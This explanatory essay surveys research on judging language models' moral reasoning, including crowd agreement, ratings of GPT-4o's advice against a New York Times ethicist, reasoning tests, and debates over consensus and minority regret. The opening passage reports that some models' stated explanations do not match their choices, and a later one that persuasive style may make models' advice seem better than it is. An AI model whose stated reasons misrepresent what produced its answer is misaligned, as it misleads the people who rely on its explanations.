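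Stated reasons may not be the ones that produced a verdict, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined the explanations of 13 models and found that nearly all used the vocabulary of the most advanced stages in a theory of moral development, whatever the model's size. In some models, the explanation did not match the choice. Models might have learned in training how mature moral reasoning sounds, though the study's evidence for this is only correlational.

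People who agree on a verdict also disagree about the reasons for it, and both reasons can be good. Russo and colleagues found that ten values, led by autonomy, made up 82 percent of the values in the models' explanations, while people's ten most common values made up only 35 percent of theirs. The models' explanations were therefore less varied than a crowd's, but not necessarily worse, since one careful adviser would also give less varied reasons than a crowd of strangers.

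### Advice that people rate highly

Another way to test a model's moral judgment is to ask people to rate its advice. Danica Dillion and colleagues did this in two studies of GPT models, published in 2025. In one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people rated a model's explanations as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's. In the other, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated the advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, above Appiah's on almost every measure, though not on nuance.

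These ratings measure perceived expertise, so they don't support the claim that GPT-4o judges well unless people can recognise good moral advice when they read it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubted that they can in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. He thought raters who read quickly might reject an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time, and he saw no reason to trust their average judgment over Appiah's.

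The natural response is to ask experts. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4 with Appiah on 20 dilemmas that his column published after the model's release. Some of the dilemmas in the study by Dillion and colleagues may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style guide. Their raters included academics and clergy, business students, and people recruited online.

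Without knowing who had written which advice, the online raters preferred GPT-4's in 60 percent of choices, the experts in 55.5 percent and the students in 51 percent. Only the online raters' preference was statistically significant. Of the 17 experts who took part, just 11 made these choices, so their result is compatible with anything from a two-to-one preference for Appiah to a three-to-one preference for GPT-4. The experts' result partly answers Marcus's objection, since they didn't clearly reject the model's advice.

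Ratings also depend on things other than the quality of the advice. In another experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 46 percent of people preferred the human expert's advice when they didn't know the source and 53 percent when they did. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to an earlier comparison of GPT-4 with undergraduates, argues that style explains the model's advantage. Terwiesch told Scientific American that a persuasive system can also persuade people that its ethical advice is good. *A moral Turing test* (2026), however, found no overall preference between justifications written by people and by models.

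### Testing the reasoning

Researchers need to test moral reasoning more directly if matching verdicts and pleasing raters are not enough. Haas and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, distinguish moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for appropriate reasons). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the main obstacles they describe. A model may reproduce patterns from its training data without reasoning about the case, which they call the facsimile problem. Moral questions involve many interacting considerations, some of them irrelevant. Models can also answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints instead of a stable one.

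In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) proposed testing whether a model can identify the morally relevant features of a case, say why they matter, weigh them, reach a coherent judgment and notice when it needs more information. A percentile based on verdicts measures at most the judgment the model reaches. A model that always guesses the popular answer could score well on verdicts without noticing that a crucial fact is missing.

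Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that recent research has been too pessimistic. They reanalysed MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. In a sample of 100 cases, free-form answers from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68 to 72 percent against those lists. When Zhu and Lazar gave the models the same list-writing task as the philosophers, the models' lists captured 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points.

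This is good evidence that the earlier test understated what the models knew. It is weaker evidence of good judgment, because small models did nearly as well. Mistral 7B captured 86 percent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its free-form answers scored only 54 percent. The models also listed many points that the philosophers did not, and a longer list is more likely to include any given point. Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a sound answer.

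In a 2026 study, irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. Changing such details is a useful test because researchers can run it without knowing the right verdict, as long as they know the details shouldn't affect it.

### What agreement among people can establish

**Evidence of moral truth.** If moral questions have right answers and people are better than chance at finding them, a majority is evidence of what is right, by the same reasoning as in the latent-truth model. If ten people each have an independent 60 percent chance of being right, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, a 7–3 vote makes the majority's answer 84 percent likely to be correct. But if each person has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the same vote makes the majority's answer 16 percent likely. For factual questions, researchers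 can check which case applies. When almost 800 people guessed the weight of an ox at an English fair in 1906, the middle guess was within 1 percent of the measured weight. Moral answers can't be checked against a measurement, and majorities in many societies have accepted slavery.

Defenders of consensus can reply that those majorities had an interest in the answer and left out the people they had enslaved. A consensus that includes everyone affected and has survived open argument is better evidence. This reply is strong, but it makes the value of a consensus depend on how people reached it. Raters who answer alone after a few seconds' thought haven't argued with anyone, and they may have learned their views from the same schools and religions. If each person has the same 60 percent chance of being right, a 70–30 vote among 100 independent people gives odds of 11 million to one that the majority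 is right, but 100 people with shared upbringings may amount to only a few independent opinions.

Some questions, such as those about social norms, have answers only because people broadly agree on them. Eriksson and colleagues note that the same behaviour can be acceptable in one society and condemned in another. If nearly everyone in a town thinks it rude to shut the door on a salesperson, then it is rude there. On such questions, a model that predicts the town's opinion has the answer, so a high percentile is direct evidence of knowledge.

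Knowledge of norms is part of good judgment because norms create moral reasons in many ordinary cases. Where people queue, pushing in is unfair to others, and someone who doesn't know the custom will misjudge it. But a norm can also be unjust. Everyone in a town may agree that women shouldn't speak at meetings, and a model's accurate report of this norm doesn't show that anyone should obey it. Knowledge of norms is therefore a larger part of good judgment about table manners than about the treatment of minorities.

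**A high percentile doesn't give a model authority over what is right.** *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) argued that an average of people's judgments can't replace ethics, because moral views develop through debate and dissent from accepted norms. The paper criticised Delphi, a 2021 system trained on crowd workers' judgments, including material from Scruples. Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, but its outputs were worded as advice. For "Drinking coffee if you're Mormon", the output was "you shouldn't", which may have been accurate as a report of a religious rule, but a survey of opinion can't support it as an instruction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem, noting that the developers presented Delphi as a future source of moral judgment and not just a summary of its data.

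A developer could avoid part of this criticism by having the model say "most people in this survey would object" instead of "it's wrong". The harder objection is that researchers have to compare a model with someone. Experts disagree too, so replacing the crowd with an expert only changes whose opinion the model matches. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learned from one ethicist's answers, and *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that it couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed.

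Critics of consensus can answer that researchers can test whether a model notices relevant facts and ignores irrelevant ones without first choosing whose verdict is right. They can also accept that agreement is some evidence that a verdict is right but deny that it settles the question. In the 70–30 example, the majority may well be right more often than the minority. That would justify examining the minority's arguments closely, but not scoring every minority answer as a failure.

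In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank argue that researchers should preserve human label variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German) because it embodies the variety of human values. One of the measures they suggest is minority regret, which is how much a minority loses by getting a model that wasn't built for it.

In the 70–30 example, members of the minority would reject every answer from a model that always gives the majority's answer, but none from a model built for them. The minority's regret is therefore 100 percentage points, and the majority's is zero. A model that gives each answer as often as people do reduces the minority's regret to 70 points but raises the majority's to 30. No single answer satisfies both groups, though a model could describe both views and how common each is.

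Often someone has to make a single decision. A hospital, for example, can't both give and withhold a treatment. Xu, Santosh and Plank reply that a court also has to issue one ruling, but it publishes the dissenting judges' opinions alongside the ruling. An AI system could likewise give one decision and record the objections to it. Publishing a dissent doesn't mean endorsing it, which also partly answers the worry that preserving variation would protect cruel opinions.

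But courts publish dissents for accountability and because later judges may find them useful, so they preserve disagreement as a means to something else. Defending it as an end in itself requires explaining why a view belongs in the record even if nobody ever learns from it. Perhaps the best answer is that people are owed a hearing on how they should live together, just as election officials count the losing side's votes even after the result is certain.
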